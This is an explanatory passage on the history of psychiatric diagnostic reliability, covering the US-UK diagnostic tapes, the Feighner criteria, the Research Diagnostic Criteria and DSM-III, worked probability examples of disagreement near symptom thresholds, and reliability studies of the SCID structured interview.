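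The two audiences disagreed badly about some of the patients. In the most often quoted case, 69 percent of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2 percent of the British. Even with only 100 psychiatrists on each side, that gap would be about 14 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

From the two percentages, we can also calculate how often two psychiatrists picked at random would agree on whether this patient had schizophrenia. Two British psychiatrists would agree 96 percent of the time, and an American and a British psychiatrist 32 percent of the time. Two Americans would agree 57 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Nearly a third of the Americans agreed with most of the British that the patient did not have schizophrenia, so the American psychiatrists were not all following a single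 rule.

Across the eight patients, the researchers found that the American concept of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and substantial parts of what they called manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder. This fits the hospital statistics, since a broader concept of schizophrenia leaves fewer patients to diagnose as manic-depressive. American and British psychiatrists might well have disagreed about a patient like Ruth, who is depressed and hears an accusing voice.

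An earlier study, *Psychiatric diagnosis* (Sandifer, Hordern and colleagues, 1968), compared the diagnoses that psychiatrists in North Carolina, London and Glasgow gave to patients in filmed interviews. It also found major differences in how psychiatrists used the categories, but the North Carolina psychiatrists used neurotic diagnoses more often. We wouldn't expect this if Americans everywhere were diagnosing neurotic patients with schizophrenia. The studies used different patients, so they don't contradict each other, but "American" may be too broad a category. A psychiatrist's habits could depend more on the city or the teaching hospital.

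We also can't tell from eight tapes how much of all diagnostic disagreement comes from differing criteria. The two audiences might have agreed almost perfectly on eight textbook cases and disagreed about every one of eight borderline cases. The tapes also leave out how a psychiatrist's idea of a disorder affects the questions he asks. If Baker thinks that suspicion and voices are enough for schizophrenia, he may stop once he has found them, while Adams goes on to ask about earlier depressions. Different criteria can therefore lead two psychiatrists in a real clinic to collect different information, but psychiatrists watching a tape have only the answers to the interviewer's questions.

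### Did they see the same symptoms?

It is tempting to put all the disagreement over the tapes down to criteria, but a joint-rating design leaves observation variance in place too.

In *Studies of the Diagnostic Process*, Katz, Cole and Lowery (1969) designed six studies in which clinicians watched a film of a patient interview, rated the patient on a standard set of symptom scales, gave a diagnosis, and answered questions about their backgrounds and how they had reached it. The symptom ratings help show where disagreement begins. If two clinicians rate the symptoms identically but choose different diagnoses, they must be using different diagnostic rules. If their ratings also differ, the disagreement may have started before they chose a diagnosis.

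Katz and his co-authors concluded that clinicians' disagreements may reflect "actual differences in their perceptions of certain kinds of pathology" rather than a preference for different terms. Some of the Americans who diagnosed schizophrenia in the most contested patient may have seen flat emotion or disordered thinking where the British saw neither. The US-UK tapes may therefore not be a pure measure of criterion variance.

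The result also seems to conflict with the Philadelphia study, in which paired psychiatrists almost always rated a patient's depression within a point of each other. But sadness may be one of the easier things to judge, because a patient can say how sad she is, whereas the psychiatrist has to judge whether her emotions are flat or her thinking is odd. Clinicians could agree well about sadness and badly about flat emotions and odd thinking, which would fit the phrase "certain kinds of pathology".

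One reason to be careful with symptom ratings, though, is that the diagnosis may influence them. Nordgaard and colleagues argue that psychiatrists quickly come to see a patient as resembling a certain prototype, a process they call *typification*, and that this impression shapes what they perceive. If Baker decides in the first five minutes that Ruth has schizophrenia, her still face may look empty to him but sad to Adams. They would then give different symptom ratings only because they had started with different ideas of schizophrenia, and this difference in rules would look like a difference in observation.

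The other reason is that a rating scale needs its own rules. Adams and Baker might perceive the same degree of suspicion, but Adams might call it "mild" and Baker "moderate". This is closer to criterion variance than to observation variance, though the criterion applies to a single symptom instead of a whole disorder.

The film studies don't establish that perception was the main problem, so the "may" in their conclusion is appropriate. But they do mean that the disagreement that remains after everyone watches the same recording is a mixture of observation and criterion variance, in unknown proportions.

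### Separating what judges see from the rules they use

To separate disagreement about symptoms from disagreement about diagnostic rules, researchers can have each judge record the symptoms and then apply one fixed rule to every record. A clerk or a computer could apply the rule, and psychiatric researchers later wrote programs that turned recorded symptoms into diagnoses. Since the rule is the same for everyone, any disagreement that remains must come from differences in the records, and any that disappears came from the judges' own rules.

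For example, suppose 100 American and 100 British psychiatrists watch a tape of Ruth. Each fills in a symptom checklist and then makes a diagnosis. Sixty of the Americans and ten of the British diagnose schizophrenia, a gap of 50. The researchers look at which findings led each group to that diagnosis and write down a typical American rule and a typical British rule. Then they apply both rules to both sets of checklists. The invented results below give the number of schizophrenia diagnoses per 100 checklists:

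| | American rule | British rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists filled in by Americans | 60 | 25 |
| Checklists filled in by British psychiatrists | 40 | 10 |

Replacing the American rule with the British one removes 35 diagnoses from the American checklists and 30 from the British checklists. Replacing the American checklists with the British ones removes 20 diagnoses under the American rule and 15 under the British rule. So criteria account for 30 to 35 of the 50 diagnoses in the gap, or 60 to 70 percent, and observation accounts for the rest. The estimate is a range because the two causes interact. The extra flatness American psychiatrists see has a larger effect if the rule counts flatness heavily.

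Using two rules is safer than using one. Suppose the researchers had chosen a single rule that depended only on whether the patient reports hearing voices. Ruth says plainly that she hears a voice, so nearly every psychiatrist would check that box, and the rule would give almost every checklist the same diagnosis. The researchers would conclude that observation variance was close to zero, even if the psychiatrists had disagreed completely about her emotions and thinking.

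Typification is harder to deal with, because a fixed rule doesn't help if the judge's first impression has already influenced their answers on the checklist. Having judges rate symptoms at intervals during the tape, before anyone mentions a diagnosis, would probably help, as would asking about specific behavior where possible (did she weep, how long did she take to answer). Another check is to ask other psychiatrists for a diagnosis based on one judge's written record. They all have the same findings, so most of their disagreement should come from their rules, though they could still interpret some of the words differently.

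The comparison of DSM-III and DSM-IV diagnoses of drug dependence, described earlier, used half of this method, since it changed only the rules. Katz and his co-authors used the other half, collecting a symptom record from every judge.

### The 1975 claim about the largest source

By the mid-1970s, there was good reason to think that differing criteria caused a lot of diagnostic disagreement. The Philadelphia psychiatrists had attributed 62.5 percent of their coded disagreements to the nomenclature, and psychiatrists watching the same patients on the US-UK tapes had differed widely. In 1975, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins identified the largest source of unreliability as differences in formal inclusion and exclusion criteria, the findings that qualify a patient for a diagnosis or rule it out.

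That claim ranks the sources of disagreement, so it needs evidence about all five. The videotapes can't provide it because they removed three of the sources. To rank them all, researchers would need psychiatrists to interview patients separately, as in ordinary practice, with recordings and symptom checklists to trace each disagreement to its cause. The Philadelphia study came closest, but its three categories don't match the five sources well.

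Spitzer, Endicott and Robins instead cited studies in which psychiatrists agreed more when they used specified criteria. In 1976, Spitzer described tests of the Research Diagnostic Criteria, a set of explicit definitions that he and his co-workers had developed. Researchers had applied the criteria to live patients and to case records stripped of all clues to the original diagnosis and treatment. Reliability was high for all the major categories and generally higher than in earlier reports. With an earlier version of the criteria, kappa for schizophrenia was 0.88 among 68 inpatients at the New York State Psychiatric Institute.

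Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss had reviewed the older studies, and *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* gives their kappa for schizophrenia as 0.57. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance, so disagreements fell from 43 percent of the chance level to 12 percent, a drop of 72 percent. If only the criteria had changed, and if they affected only criterion variance, then criterion variance would have caused at least 72 percent of the original disagreement, easily making it the largest source.

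Neither condition can safely be assumed to hold. The older studies used different patients, psychiatrists and designs, and Spitzer himself had insisted that reliability is a property of a procedure applied to a particular population. Psychiatrists at a research institute where colleagues had helped write the criteria might have agreed unusually well under any system. The case-record studies also gave every judge the same information, so part of their advantage over studies with separate interviews did not come from the criteria. In 1989 Spitzer still described the result as a comparison with "previous studies", where reliability had been considerably lower. A better test would have the same psychiatrists diagnose the same cases with and without the criteria, or would randomly split one group and give the criteria to only one half.

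The second condition probably fails as well, because psychiatrists also use a list of criteria to decide what to ask about and look for. If the list includes voices that comment on the patient's actions, Baker is less likely to forget to ask about them, and Adams is less likely to overlook them when a patient describes them. Explicit criteria can therefore reduce information and observation variance too, so the improvement would overstate how much of the original disagreement came from differing rules. It could also understate that share, because psychiatrists may still interpret written criteria differently, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

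Criteria did not always improve agreement this much. According to the same recent survey, studies before DSM-III that used criteria and structured interviews found better agreement for some disorders but not for others. In one of them, kappa for schizophrenia was 0.58, almost exactly the old figure.

Spitzer, Endicott and Robins inferred how much disagreement vague criteria caused from how well explicit criteria seemed to reduce it. Their conclusion is plausible, and probably right for disagreements between American and British psychiatrists. It is less certain for two psychiatrists on the same ward, who may have learned the same unwritten rules from the same teacher and disagree mainly because one of them asked better questions. The ranking of the sources of disagreement could well differ between settings.

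Later accounts sometimes simplify the list. The textbook chapter *Interviewing Methods*, for instance, names information variance and criterion variance as the two fundamental sources of disagreement between clinicians, leaving out observation variance, which the film studies had raised.

Spitzer, Endicott and Robins proposed putting specified criteria into DSM-III, and they expected this to improve the reliability and validity of routine psychiatric diagnosis. This was a large step because researchers had developed the criteria for their own studies, where a team can train together and discuss difficult cases, while most psychiatrists using DSM-III would have only the book.

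## How explicit diagnostic criteria work

In 1980, DSM-III gave nearly every disorder a lettered list of *operational criteria*. These criteria specify which findings a diagnosis requires, which are enough for it, and which rule it out, as well as how many symptoms the patient must have and for how long. A group in St. Louis had developed the format about ten years earlier for its own research.

### From St. Louis to DSM-III

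In 1967 John Feighner, a psychiatric resident at Washington University in St. Louis, suggested publishing a review of the papers that gave psychiatric diagnosis a scientific basis. His colleagues Eli Robins, Samuel Guze, George Winokur, Robert Woodruff and Rod Muñoz joined him. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, by Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, describes how the six found the published definitions incomplete or vague and gradually began to write their own. They met in Robins's office for about nine months and decided every change by consensus. Muñoz was one of the six and Murphy worked in the same department, so parts of this history rest on memories about forty years old.

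*Diagnostic Criteria for Use in Psychiatric Research* (Feighner, Robins and colleagues, 1972) gave criteria for 14 illnesses and for secondary depression, which is depression that follows another illness. Some later writers count 15 disorders, probably because they include secondary depression. Feighner and colleagues based the criteria on follow-up studies, family studies, and studies of inpatients and outpatients, and they expected other groups to test and revise them.

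The evidence was much better for some disorders than for others. Hysteria, then the name for a condition with many unexplained physical complaints, had some of the best evidence. Robins and his mentor Mandel Cohen had compared 50 women diagnosed with hysteria with 50 healthy women and found 39 symptoms that were significantly more common in the patients. Thirty-two of these went into the criteria. In a 1962 study that used nearly the same list, 90 percent of the patients who met its criteria still had the diagnosis six to eight years later.

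For depression, Feighner relied on a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues that required a change of mood and six of ten symptoms. When another psychiatrist later asked Cassidy how he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." The St. Louis group dropped constipation because most constipated people aren't depressed. The group also added guilt, made some smaller changes, and required five of eight symptoms. As far as Kendler and colleagues know, the group never ran a study to test either that cut-off or the six months of illness the group required for schizophrenia.

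The group also left out some signs because it doubted that psychiatrists could judge them reliably. An earlier list for antisocial personality had included "lack of guilt", but Muñoz recalls that the group found it too difficult to evaluate. Eli Robins thought that "flat affect", the emotional flatness often associated with schizophrenia, was mostly an impression in the mind of the examiner, and the group's criteria for schizophrenia do not mention it. Under these criteria, Adams and Baker, who read Ruth's still face in opposite ways, would have had one less thing to disagree about. The drawback is that a psychiatrist who can recognize flat affect cannot count it toward the diagnosis.

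Adding numbers to a definition did not always improve it. DSM-II was loosely worded but had numerical rules for alcoholism, and a drinker who became intoxicated four times a year could qualify for "episodic excessive drinking". The St. Louis group removed questions about how much and how often people drank because the answers were hard to trust. Guze and his colleagues had reviewed 96 people they had diagnosed as alcoholic and found that leaving these questions out did not affect the diagnosis. This was one of the few times the group compared two versions of a rule before choosing one.

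In 1972 a large American research program on depression needed diagnoses that meant the same thing at each of its sites, and Spitzer was in charge of producing them. Martin Katz, who had run the film studies of diagnosis and now helped to direct the program, suggested that Spitzer work with Eli Robins. Spitzer made about six trips to St. Louis, and he, Robins and Jean Endicott wrote the Research Diagnostic Criteria, or RDC. As the list of categories grew, Robins kept asking what the evidence was. They issued the RDC in 1975 and revised it up to 1978. It covered 25 categories, according to Aboraya and colleagues.

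Spitzer then led the work on DSM-III and used these two sets of criteria as precedents to persuade its task force. Only one member objected, arguing that operational criteria belonged in research. By Spitzer's count, the manual included criteria for virtually all of its more than 200 disorders. He wrote that the St. Louis group had chosen its 15 disorders because it believed research had validated them. Research seems unlikely to have validated most of the others within eight years, so many of the new criteria were probably based more on clinical opinion.

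### The criteria for a major depressive episode

*Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association*, a reprint from the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology, gives the DSM-III criteria for the psychoses and mood disorders. The criteria for a major depressive episode have five parts, A to E, and a patient must meet all of them.

Part A requires the patient to have a low or irritable mood, or to have lost interest or pleasure in almost all usual activities. The disturbance must be prominent and fairly persistent. Ruth, the bookkeeper who has felt hopeless for a month, meets Part A.

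Part B combines a count with a duration. At least four of these eight symptoms must have been present nearly every day for at least two weeks:

1. poor appetite or weight loss, or increased appetite or weight gain
2. sleeping too little or too much
3. agitation or slowing that goes beyond a subjective feeling
4. loss of interest or pleasure, or of sexual drive
5. fatigue
6. worthlessness, self-reproach or excessive guilt
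7. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
8. thoughts of death or suicide

Ruth sleeps badly. She may also be slowed and may feel worthless, but a psychiatrist would have to ask about most of the rest.

Parts C, D and E are exclusions. Part C rules out the diagnosis if bizarre behavior, or preoccupation with delusions or hallucinations that don't fit the mood, dominates when the mood symptoms are absent. Part D rules it out if the episode is superimposed on schizophrenia or certain related disorders, and part E if an organic disorder or ordinary bereavement explains it.

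The nearest category in DSM-II was "manic-depressive illness, depressed type". Its description mentions "severely depressed mood" and mental and motor slowing that occasionally progresses to stupor, and notes that uneasiness, perplexity and agitation "may also be present". A student could get a fair picture of a severely depressed patient from this, probably a more vivid one than from the DSM-III list, but it sets no minimum number or duration of symptoms. It attributes any hallucinations to the mood disorder and gives no test for telling them from those of schizophrenia. The psychiatrist also had to judge the cause, because a depression that seemed to follow from some experience belonged under "psychotic depressive reaction".

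DSM-III comes close to settling the dispute over Ruth. Baker called her schizophrenic because she hears a voice and suspects that her colleagues talk about her. In DSM-III, a voice of this kind counts toward schizophrenia only if what it says has "no apparent relation to depression or elation". Ruth feels hopeless and the voice calls her worthless, so what it says is plainly related to depression. Her suspicions could still count, because DSM-III accepts a persecutory delusion if the patient also has hallucinations of any type. But schizophrenia also requires six months of continuous illness, and Ruth has been ill for only one month. Schizophreniform disorder, the manual's category for shorter illnesses, is also ruled out if her depression came first and has lasted throughout.

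If Baker still diagnosed schizophrenia, he would now be making an observer error, which he wasn't in 1960. But the diagnosis also depends on facts that the psychiatrists may not have collected. If Ruth told Adams that the despair came first and told Baker that the voice did, they could apply the criteria perfectly and still disagree. Explicit rules can turn a disagreement about definitions into one about the patient's history, which a psychiatrist can at least ask about.

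### How much two patients can differ

When a diagnosis requires four of eight symptoms, no single symptom is necessary. Guze defended this kind of definition a few years after the Feighner criteria appeared. He argued that psychiatric disorders rarely have a single identifying feature, and that patients with the same disorder typically share many features, but no one feature is common to all of them. Biologists call such a category *polythetic*.

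The number of combinations is easy to work out. There are 70 ways to have exactly four of the eight symptoms, 56 ways to have five, 28 to have six, 8 to have seven and 1 to have all eight:

$$70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 163$$

Requiring five symptoms, as in the Feighner criteria and the RDC, would leave 93 combinations. Lowering the threshold to four added 70 combinations, each with exactly four symptoms.

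Two patients with the diagnosis may have no symptom in common. One is sad, eats little, sleeps badly, moves slowly and is exhausted. The other isn't especially sad but has lost interest in everything, feels guilty, can't concentrate and thinks about suicide. The second patient needs only three other symptoms because her loss of interest counts twice, as the required finding in part A and as one of the eight symptoms in part B.

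Even 163 is an undercount, because three of the items can be met in opposite ways. A man who sleeps four hours a night and a man who sleeps fourteen both satisfy the item on sleep. Counting the two directions separately for appetite, sleep and movement raises the number of combinations to 662.

Most of these combinations are probably rare, since symptoms of depression tend to occur together. Patients with different symptoms may also have the same illness, as happens with influenza. But even when psychiatrists agree on the label, they can't tell from it exactly which symptoms a patient has. If Adams writes "major depression" on a referral, Baker knows that the patient met the criteria, but not whether the patient can't sleep or can't get out of bed.

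### What DSM-III did about the complaints of 1962

The Philadelphia psychiatrists had complained that the criteria were unclear, that some distinctions were too fine, and that they had to choose one main diagnosis. The lists addressed the first complaint. DSM-III also addressed the other two, though less successfully.

DSM-III removed some distinctions by merging categories. DSM-II had a separate diagnosis of involutional melancholia for depressions that began in later middle age, even though its text stated that "opinion is divided" about whether anyone could tell it from other mood disorders. The DSM-III criteria for a major depressive episode don't distinguish adults by age, or depressions by cause except for organic disorders and bereavement, so they cover severe depressions that DSM-II had divided among several categories. Two psychiatrists who had disagreed about whether Ruth's depression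 was a reaction to stress no longer had to settle that question to diagnose her.

DSM-III also added new boundaries between diagnoses. An illness that met the other criteria for schizophrenia was called schizophrenia if it had lasted at least six months, and schizophreniform disorder if it had lasted between two weeks and six months. These boundaries were as fine as any in DSM-I, and DSM-III had many more categories, but a psychiatrist could look up where each boundary fell. A duration rule works well if someone knows when the illness started, but an illness that begins with a gradual withdrawal from friends may not have an obvious first day.

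The choice of line matters too. INHN's *Research Diagnostic Criteria* reprints the Feighner criteria and the RDC, and with DSM-III they make three explicit sets with different numbers:

| | Symptoms needed for depression | Minimum duration of depression | Minimum duration of schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feighner criteria, 1972 | 5 of 8, or 4 for "probable" | One month | Six months |
| RDC, 1978 | 5 of 8, or 4 for "probable" | One week for "probable", over two weeks for "definite" | Two weeks |
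| DSM-III, 1980 | 4 of 8 | Two weeks | Six months |

Different sets of explicit criteria can give the same patient different diagnoses. For example, a man has spent three weeks hearing voices that comment on everything he does and believing that strangers are putting thoughts into his head. He has stopped working, his mood is normal, and he has no organic illness. He has definite schizophrenia by the RDC and schizophreniform disorder by DSM-III. By the Feighner criteria he has neither, and the psychiatrist would have to use "undiagnosed psychiatric illness". Psychiatrists could agree perfectly about him if they all used the same set. The long duration required by the Feighner criteria came from Eli Robins, who believed that schizophrenia was a deteriorating disorder and that its course mattered more than the character of the delusions.

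DSM-II and DSM-III both addressed the complaint about having to choose one main diagnosis. According to Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, DSM-I didn't allow a patient to have several psychiatric diagnoses at once, and DSM-II lifted this ban in 1968. DSM-III then added separate scales, or *axes*, for different kinds of information. Axis I was for most disorders, Axis II mainly for personality disorders, and the others for physical illness, recent stress and how well the patient had been coping. A psychiatrist who saw both a depression and a long-standing personality disorder could now record each on its own axis, without deciding which was the real diagnosis.

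The axes don't help with a man who has both heavy drinking and severe anxiety, because both belong on Axis I. He can receive two diagnoses, but in many other cases the DSM-III exclusions prevent a second one. For example, a major depressive episode superimposed on schizophrenia does not count as major depression. Such rules of precedence make psychiatrists agree by having them all leave out the same diagnosis. When the 1987 revision removed this hierarchy, epidemiologists began to find far more people with several disorders at once.

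The Feighner criteria had handled the problem more bluntly, with an "undiagnosed" category that let a psychiatrist decline to choose. Guze and his colleagues found that it suited as many as a third of their cases. Agreement on the rest would look better because most of the patients who were hardest to diagnose would have been left out.

### Words that still need interpreting

Operational criteria define a disorder in terms of symptoms, but someone still has to decide whether each symptom is present. Twenty-six years after DSM-III, Aboraya and colleagues still considered the criteria for some disorders vague.

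In DSM-III, a diagnosis of schizophrenia can depend on the word "bizarre". One bizarre delusion is enough to meet the symptom requirement, while an ordinary persecutory delusion is not enough unless the patient also hallucinates. The manual describes a bizarre delusion as "patently absurd", with "no possible basis in fact", and gives examples such as the belief that other people can hear one's thoughts. A woman's delusion that her husband is poisoning her isn't bizarre, because it could be true. But if she believes that her dentist has put a transmitter in her tooth, one psychiatrist may think this absurd, and another may think it possible because transmitters are small and teeth have fillings. Both psychiatrists have the same patient, the same answers and the same manual, so their disagreement is still criterion variance, although the criteria have narrowed it from a whole disorder to one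 adjective.

Many of the other words also leave room for judgment. Weight loss counts only when it is "significant", and a loosening of the links between a patient's thoughts only when it is "marked". A depression does not rule out schizophrenia if it was "brief" relative to the psychotic symptoms, but the psychiatrist decides how brief. A number can replace some of these words, though it is harder to see what number could replace "bizarre". For weight loss, the Feighner criteria specify two pounds a week, or ten pounds or more a year, in someone who isn't dieting.

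The DSM-III task force gave up on writing criteria for one disorder, schizoaffective disorder, the category between schizophrenia and the mood disorders. It kept the category in the manual but explained that there was "no consensus on how this category should be defined". Psychiatrists were to use it when they couldn't tell with any certainty whether a patient had schizophrenia or a mood disorder. The decision was candid, but it left no rule for diagnosing some of the patients American and British psychiatrists were most likely to disagree about.

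### Patients near the threshold

Requiring a minimum number of symptoms creates a problem even if every criterion is clearly worded. Depression ranges from slight to severe, but the rule allows only a yes or no, so one symptom more or less can reverse the diagnosis.

Later editions of the manual count low mood and loss of interest with the other symptoms, making nine in all, of which a patient needs five. Suppose Ruth has exactly five. Adams and Baker both know the rule and apply it well, but each has a 10 percent chance of getting any given symptom wrong, either missing one she has or recording one she doesn't. Assume these errors are independent, and ignore the requirement that low mood or loss of interest be among the five.

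Adams will diagnose depression if he correctly records all five symptoms, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. He will also diagnose it if he misses one symptom but wrongly records at least one of the four the patient lacks. The chance of missing exactly one is 0.328 and the chance of recording at least one false symptom is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344, so the chance of both is 0.113. Missing two or more and wrongly recording at least as many adds about 0.004. The total probability that he diagnoses depression is about 0.71.

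Baker's chance is the same. They agree if both say yes or both say no:

$$0.71^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.59$$

So two careful psychiatrists with a perfectly clear rule agree about Ruth 59 percent of the time, when tossing coins would give 50. Yet they agree on any single symptom 82 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for patients with other numbers of symptoms:

| Symptoms the patient has | Chance that one judge diagnoses depression | Chance that two judges agree |
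|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 84% |
| 7 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 8 | Over 0.99 | 99% |

The judges are equally skilled in every row. If four in ten of a clinic's patients had four or five symptoms and all the others had one or eight, the judges would agree 83 percent of the time. If no patients were near the threshold, they would agree 99 percent of the time. A researcher who recruits only obvious cases and healthy volunteers can therefore report excellent agreement between judges using any reasonable set of criteria.

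In practice, errors on different symptoms probably aren't independent. A psychiatrist who decides early that a patient is depressed may record every doubtful symptom as present, or as absent if they decide the opposite. A first impression could then shift the count by two or three, and the diagnosis of a patient with seven symptoms would be less reliable than the table suggests.

Rewriting the symptom definitions makes diagnoses near the threshold more reliable only if it lowers the error rate for each symptom. Moving the threshold just changes which patients are close to it. The Feighner criteria and the RDC called a depression "definite" with five symptoms and "probable" with four, so an error of one symptom often changed the degree of confidence rather than the diagnosis. But an error could still move a patient between "probable" and no diagnosis. And whenever a study or a hospital has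 to turn the grades into a yes or a no, an error of one symptom at the cutoff changes the answer, just as it would without grades. DSM-III dropped the grades for depression and kept only the yes or no.

### The first tests

Surís and colleagues cite the psychiatrist John Helzer and his co-workers, who argued that valid criteria are of little use if clinicians using them can't agree on the diagnosis. Helzer's group tested the St. Louis approach in a 1977 test-retest study, in which psychiatrists examined the same patients separately, using explicit criteria and a structured interview. The kappa of 0.58 for schizophrenia mentioned earlier comes from this study. That is disappointing for a disorder with such simple criteria, even allowing for the separate interviews.

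Spitzer, Endicott and Robins published their reliability studies of the RDC in 1978 and, by Spitzer's account, again found better agreement than earlier research had. It isn't clear why the kappa for schizophrenia in Helzer's study was so far below the 0.88 that Spitzer had reported in 1976. Both the criteria and the patients were different. The Feighner criteria for schizophrenia also require the psychiatrist to find out about at least six months of the patient's past, which could easily lower agreement between separate interviews.

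These studies tested explicit criteria combined with structured interviews, and research teams could also train together. The committee that commissioned the RDC was developing a standard clinical interview at the same time, and Surís and colleagues write that researchers could not properly measure the reliability of explicit criteria until structured interviews existed. To find out what the criteria contributed, researchers would have needed to compare four groups of similar psychiatrists: one using only the criteria, one using only a structured interview, one using both, and one using neither. Without the criteria-only group, nobody could say how well the criteria would work for a doctor who read them in a book and went on interviewing patients as before.

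The official trials of the new manual did not isolate the effect of the criteria either. *DSM-III field trials* suggests the inclusion of diagnostic criteria as one of four possible reasons for the better agreement the trials found, along with changes in the classification itself, the separation of Axis I from Axis II, and more systematic descriptions of the disorders.

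## How structured interviews work, and what disagreement they leave

A psychiatrist can apply a criterion only to something the patient has said or shown. Suppose Ruth has six of the nine symptoms of depression listed in later editions of the manual, one more than the diagnosis requires. Adams asks about all nine. Baker interviews in his usual way and leaves out two. If he omits them at random, there is a 42 percent chance (15 of the 36 possible pairs) that Ruth has both, in which case he counts only four symptoms and misses the depression. Clearer criteria would not help him, because he and Adams already agree on what the criteria mean.

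A *structured interview* deals with this problem by prescribing the questions and the rules for scoring the answers. *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, Kirk and Kutchins's skeptical history of the claims made for DSM-III, describes diagnostic criteria and structured interviews as two innovations that research psychiatrists were developing in the 1970s.

### One module of the SCID

The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which Spitzer wrote with Janet Williams, Miriam Gibbon and Michael First, became the standard example of a structured interview. According to *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R* (Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt, 1994), it was the first interview based solely on the DSM-III criteria, and its form includes those criteria. The interviewer begins with open questions about the present illness and earlier episodes, then works through separate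 modules for areas such as mood, psychosis and anxiety.

In the mood module, the interviewer first asks Ruth whether she has recently felt depressed or down for most of the day, nearly every day. If she answers "I suppose so," that isn't enough to score, so the interviewer asks follow-up questions, or *probes*, about what the mood was like and how long it lasted. Segal and colleagues note that the interviewer may also rephrase a question, challenge an answer or ask for clarification.

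The interviewer then scores the criterion as absent, below the threshold or present, or uses a separate code if there is too little information. The score is the interviewer's judgment, so a patient can say yes and still be scored "absent". The interviewer next asks about loss of interest. If Ruth has neither low mood nor loss of interest, she can't meet the criteria for a current depressive episode, and the interviewer follows a *skip rule* to the next section. Since she has been hopeless for a month, the interviewer goes on to ask about her appetite, sleep, energy and the other symptoms, counts those scored as present, and checks the exclusions.

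Later, in the psychosis module, the interviewer has to find out whether Ruth has ever heard the voice when she wasn't depressed. Adams and Baker might never have thought to ask this in 1960, but under DSM-III the diagnosis can depend on the answer.

Skip rules save a lot of time, but they make the first questions in a section very important. Suppose a woman has eight symptoms of depression, far above the threshold, but has a 10 percent chance in any interview of denying both low mood and loss of interest. Two interviews would then give different results 18 percent of the time, even if the interviewers scored everything else perfectly, because one interviewer would skip the questions about her other symptoms.

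### How much to leave to the interviewer

Structured interviews differ in how much they leave to the interviewer's judgment. The Diagnostic Interview Schedule (DIS), which the US National Institute of Mental Health sponsored, leaves very little. The questions are fixed, the answers are yes or no, and a computer makes the diagnosis. Trained lay people can use it, which makes it practical for large surveys. But if a patient misunderstands a question, the interviewer has little freedom to find out.

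Later accounts disagree about the position Spitzer took in his 1983 paper on whether clinicians were still necessary. Nordgaard and colleagues cite it as an argument for replacing expensive, unreliable clinicians with lay interviewers who keep to the script. Segal and colleagues report that Spitzer concluded clinicians probably were necessary. He helped design the SCID, which relies on judgment at every step, so it fits the second reading better.

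Two older interviews also rely on clinical judgment. The British psychiatrist John Wing and his colleagues developed the Present State Examination (PSE), and Endicott and Spitzer wrote the Schedule for Affective Disorders and Schizophrenia (SADS) for use with the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Both came before DSM-III, which Segal and colleagues count as a limitation, but it can also be an advantage. A clinician using the PSE goes through the symptoms by topic and questions the patient until it is clear whether each one, as defined in a glossary, is present. Researchers can later apply new criteria to such a record. A SCID record is less useful for this because the interviewer may have skipped questions needed to apply the new criteria.

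### What happens when two people conduct the interview

The developers of the SCID ran its most extensive early test, which Williams and colleagues published in 1992 and Segal and colleagues describe in detail. The study included 390 patients and 202 non-patients at six sites in the United States and one in Germany. Twenty-five mental health professionals trained in the SCID worked in randomly matched pairs, and both members of a pair interviewed the same person separately within two weeks.

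The average kappa for current disorders was 0.61 in patients and 0.37 in non-patients. Among patients, it ranged from 0.40 for dysthymia, a milder, long-lasting depression, to 0.86 for bulimia.

For major depression, kappa was 0.64 in patients, 31 percent of whom had the diagnosis, and 0.42 in non-patients, of whom 4 percent did. These figures imply that the pairs of interviewers agreed on about 85 percent of patients and 95 percent of non-patients. But they were less likely to agree on a positive diagnosis in non-patients. If one interviewer diagnosed depression in a patient, the other did too about 75 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a non-patient. Depressed people who haven't sought treatment are probably more often near the threshold for diagnosis. The low rate of confirmation is a problem for surveys of the general population, where most people are well and the researchers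 want to count the few who are not.

Joint-rating studies of the SCID usually gave higher figures. Segal and colleagues also review a Norwegian study by Skre and colleagues, in which raters scored recordings of 54 interviews:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, shared recording (Skre and colleagues) | Kappa, separate interviews (Williams and colleagues, patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.94 | 0.65 |
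| Major depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Panic disorder | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Dysthymia | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Bipolar disorder is the exception, but only two of the Norwegian participants had it, so the Norwegian kappa for it means very little. The studies also used different participants and interviewers, which could partly explain the gap in the other rows.

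*Method Matters* (Chmielewski et al., 2015) compared the two designs in one group of psychiatric patients. Interviewers used the SCID with 339 patients. A second interviewer saw 218 of them separately, and for 49 patients a second rater scored a recording of the first interview. The average kappa was 0.80 for the recordings and 0.47 for the separate interviews. Disagreement was therefore 20 percent of the level expected by chance with a shared recording and 53 percent with separate interviews. About three fifths of the disagreement between separate interviewers appeared only when patients were interviewed twice.

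That three fifths could include subject and occasion variance as well as information variance. However, the patients also filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. Their answers were very stable, and changes in them were not associated with changes in diagnosis. If patients had been getting better or worse between interviews, their answers should have changed at least somewhat to match. More likely, patients in much the same condition gave the two interviewers different accounts.

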